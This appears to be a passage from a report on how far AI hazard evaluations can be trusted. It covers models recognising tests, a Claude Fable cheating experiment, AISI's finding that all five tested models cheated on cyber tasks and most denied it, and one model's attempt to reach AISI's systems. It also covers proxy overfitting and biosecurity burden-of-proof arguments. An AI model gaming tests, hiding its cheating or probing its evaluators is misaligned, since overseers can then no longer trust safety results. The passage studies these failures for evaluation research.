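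Evaluators check whether a model recognises a test partly by reading the reasoning it writes down, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do this may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months.

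A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) shows how much a score can change. The researcher peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
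| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the newer model seems to cheat about an eighth as often as the older one, but without it, the newer model cheats about three fifths as often. A developer who tested only with the line would greatly overestimate the improvement. peralice calls the results tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single task.

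Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain part of peralice's result, since the extra line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured.

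Models can also raise a score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating could cause a false alarm if a model passed a test without the ability the test was supposed to measure. But the cheating itself can also be alarming. On one test that was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This shouldn't count as solving the task, but it is a good reason to worry about what the model might do elsewhere.

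Developers can check tests of a model's ordinary conduct against real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. But there is no comparable record of real use for checking tests of whether a model would help with biological attacks.

### How pressure to pass weakens a proxy

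A proxy becomes less reliable when people try to improve their scores on it, even if they are honest. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a mitigation and keeps the one that lowers the score most. Each version's measured reduction is the sum of a real loss of hazardous ability, which averages 10 points, and the effect of quirks in the test questions, which averages zero. The two vary independently between versions, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

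The score is right on average for a version chosen at random, but the version with the largest measured reduction probably got some of its lead from the quirk. On average, that version lowers the score by about 23 points but the ability by only about 17. With 100 versions to choose from, the reductions are about 28 and 19 points. The test is still useful for selection because the chosen version is better than average, but its score overstates the improvement, and the overstatement grows as more versions are tried.

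The damage is greater if a model's quirks are easier to change than its abilities. Training a model to refuse familiar test questions takes less work than making it unable to help a determined user. If developers repeatedly train a model on tests it has failed, they may also teach it to recognise tests. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the WMDP questions out of their method for removing hazardous knowledge, but later researchers who tune a method until the model's WMDP score is near chance are still optimising for the test.

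Developers have a strong reason to want low scores on hazard proxies. They lost their simplest safety argument when models began to score highly, and a mitigation that lowers the score appears to restore it. Drug companies have a similar incentive when regulators can approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, but they may still have to run a confirmatory trial.

### Who has to prove what?

If hazard proxies are so unreliable, a developer might argue that high scores can be ignored as well as low ones. A common response is that the burden of proof should differ between the two. The argument runs as follows:

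1. Anyone who wants to expose the public to a serious risk should first show that the risk is acceptable.
2. An unvalidated surrogate can't show this. It is therefore a reason to withhold a drug that has no better evidence, and a low hazard score is not enough to clear a model.
3. Doubts about a proxy make its warnings uncertain, but they don't show that the warnings are false.
4. Ignoring a true warning of catastrophe could cost far more than acting on a false one.
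5. The lack of validation is therefore not by itself a reason to dismiss a warning of catastrophe.

Clymer and colleagues accept something like the first premise. They want developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument that the probability of a catastrophe is below a threshold such as 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse harms. They also want reviewers to consider an opposing "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Someone who thinks software should be legal until critics prove it harmful would reject this premise. Medicine doesn't apply it rigidly, as accelerated approval shows.

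The third premise is true but doesn't establish much. A score with no connection to the harm should not change anyone's decision, however terrible the harm would be. Otherwise, a coin toss could justify stopping a release. The argument needs some reason to think that the proxy and the harm are connected. Biology benchmarks meet this low standard because a biological attack requires some of the knowledge they cover. That link is closer to the evidence for a candidate surrogate than to the evidence for a validated one.

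The fourth premise faces the most serious objection, which is that false alarms also cause harm. A filter that blocks dangerous questions may also block a vaccine researcher's, and patients may die waiting for treatments the research would have produced. Li and colleagues warn that removing cybersecurity knowledge from a model may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved researchers the unaltered model, which would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

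Repeated false alarms can also lead developers and regulators to stop taking a test seriously and miss its real warnings. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. It raises 18 true alarms and 196 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are real.

In the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, the median forecaster thought that the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise by 0.4 percentage points if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. At $1 trillion per outbreak, that is an expected loss of roughly $4 billion, so a precaution that prevented half of it would be worth up to $2 billion. A filter costing tens of millions of dollars would easily be worthwhile, but a year without AI in biology might not be. The estimate could be far too low, because an outbreak could cost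 much more than $1 trillion, or too high, because no laboratory trial has found a fivefold uplift.

On balance, the burden-of-proof argument justifies acting on an unvalidated warning when the precaution is minor and easy to reverse, such as tighter filtering while evaluators run a better test. It doesn't justify treating every high score as proof of danger or halting useful research indefinitely. Waiting for certainty would also be a mistake. Barnett and Thiergart argue that because tests can miss abilities, a test can indicate the latest point at which developers must act, but they may have needed to act sooner.

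### Two readings of the null laboratory result

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI completed the core tasks about as often as novices without it. One side treats this as evidence that the risk is lower than benchmarks suggested, while the other treats it as evidence only about one group of users and one generation of models.

The first reading has a solid basis, because the trial is closer to the harm than any written test. Anyone who would have worried more if the trial had shown a large uplift should worry at least slightly less because it didn't. Otherwise they would be treating the trial as evidence only when it supported their view.

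How much the trial should reassure someone depends on the size of the effect they feared. The trial's counts are about 39 times as likely if AI makes no difference as they are if AI multiplies the success rate by five, but only about 2.6 times as likely as they are if AI doubles it. These figures use the internet-only success rate that best fits the counts under each hypothesis. Someone who initially considered no effect and a doubling equally likely, and ruled out everything else, should now put the probability of a doubling at about 28%.

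The second reading is that the trial's result may not hold for experts, because its participants had almost no laboratory experience. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from better models long before novices do. Some past attackers were highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist. If highly trained attackers are the main threat, a trial on novices would give a late warning.

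Novices still matter because there are so many more of them. If they outnumber trained virologists by 10,000 to 1, and the same small fraction of each group wants to cause a catastrophe, a virologist would have to be more than 10,000 times as likely to succeed for virologists to pose the greater total risk. That is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, in which case even a small uplift to novices could be important. The null result is therefore relevant to part of the danger, but it can't replace a trial on experts.

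The models' age is a stronger objection to relying on the result now, because 2026 models avoid some of the bad advice that contributed to failures in the cloning task. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that a current model is safe to release needs a separate reason to think better advice would not have changed the outcome.
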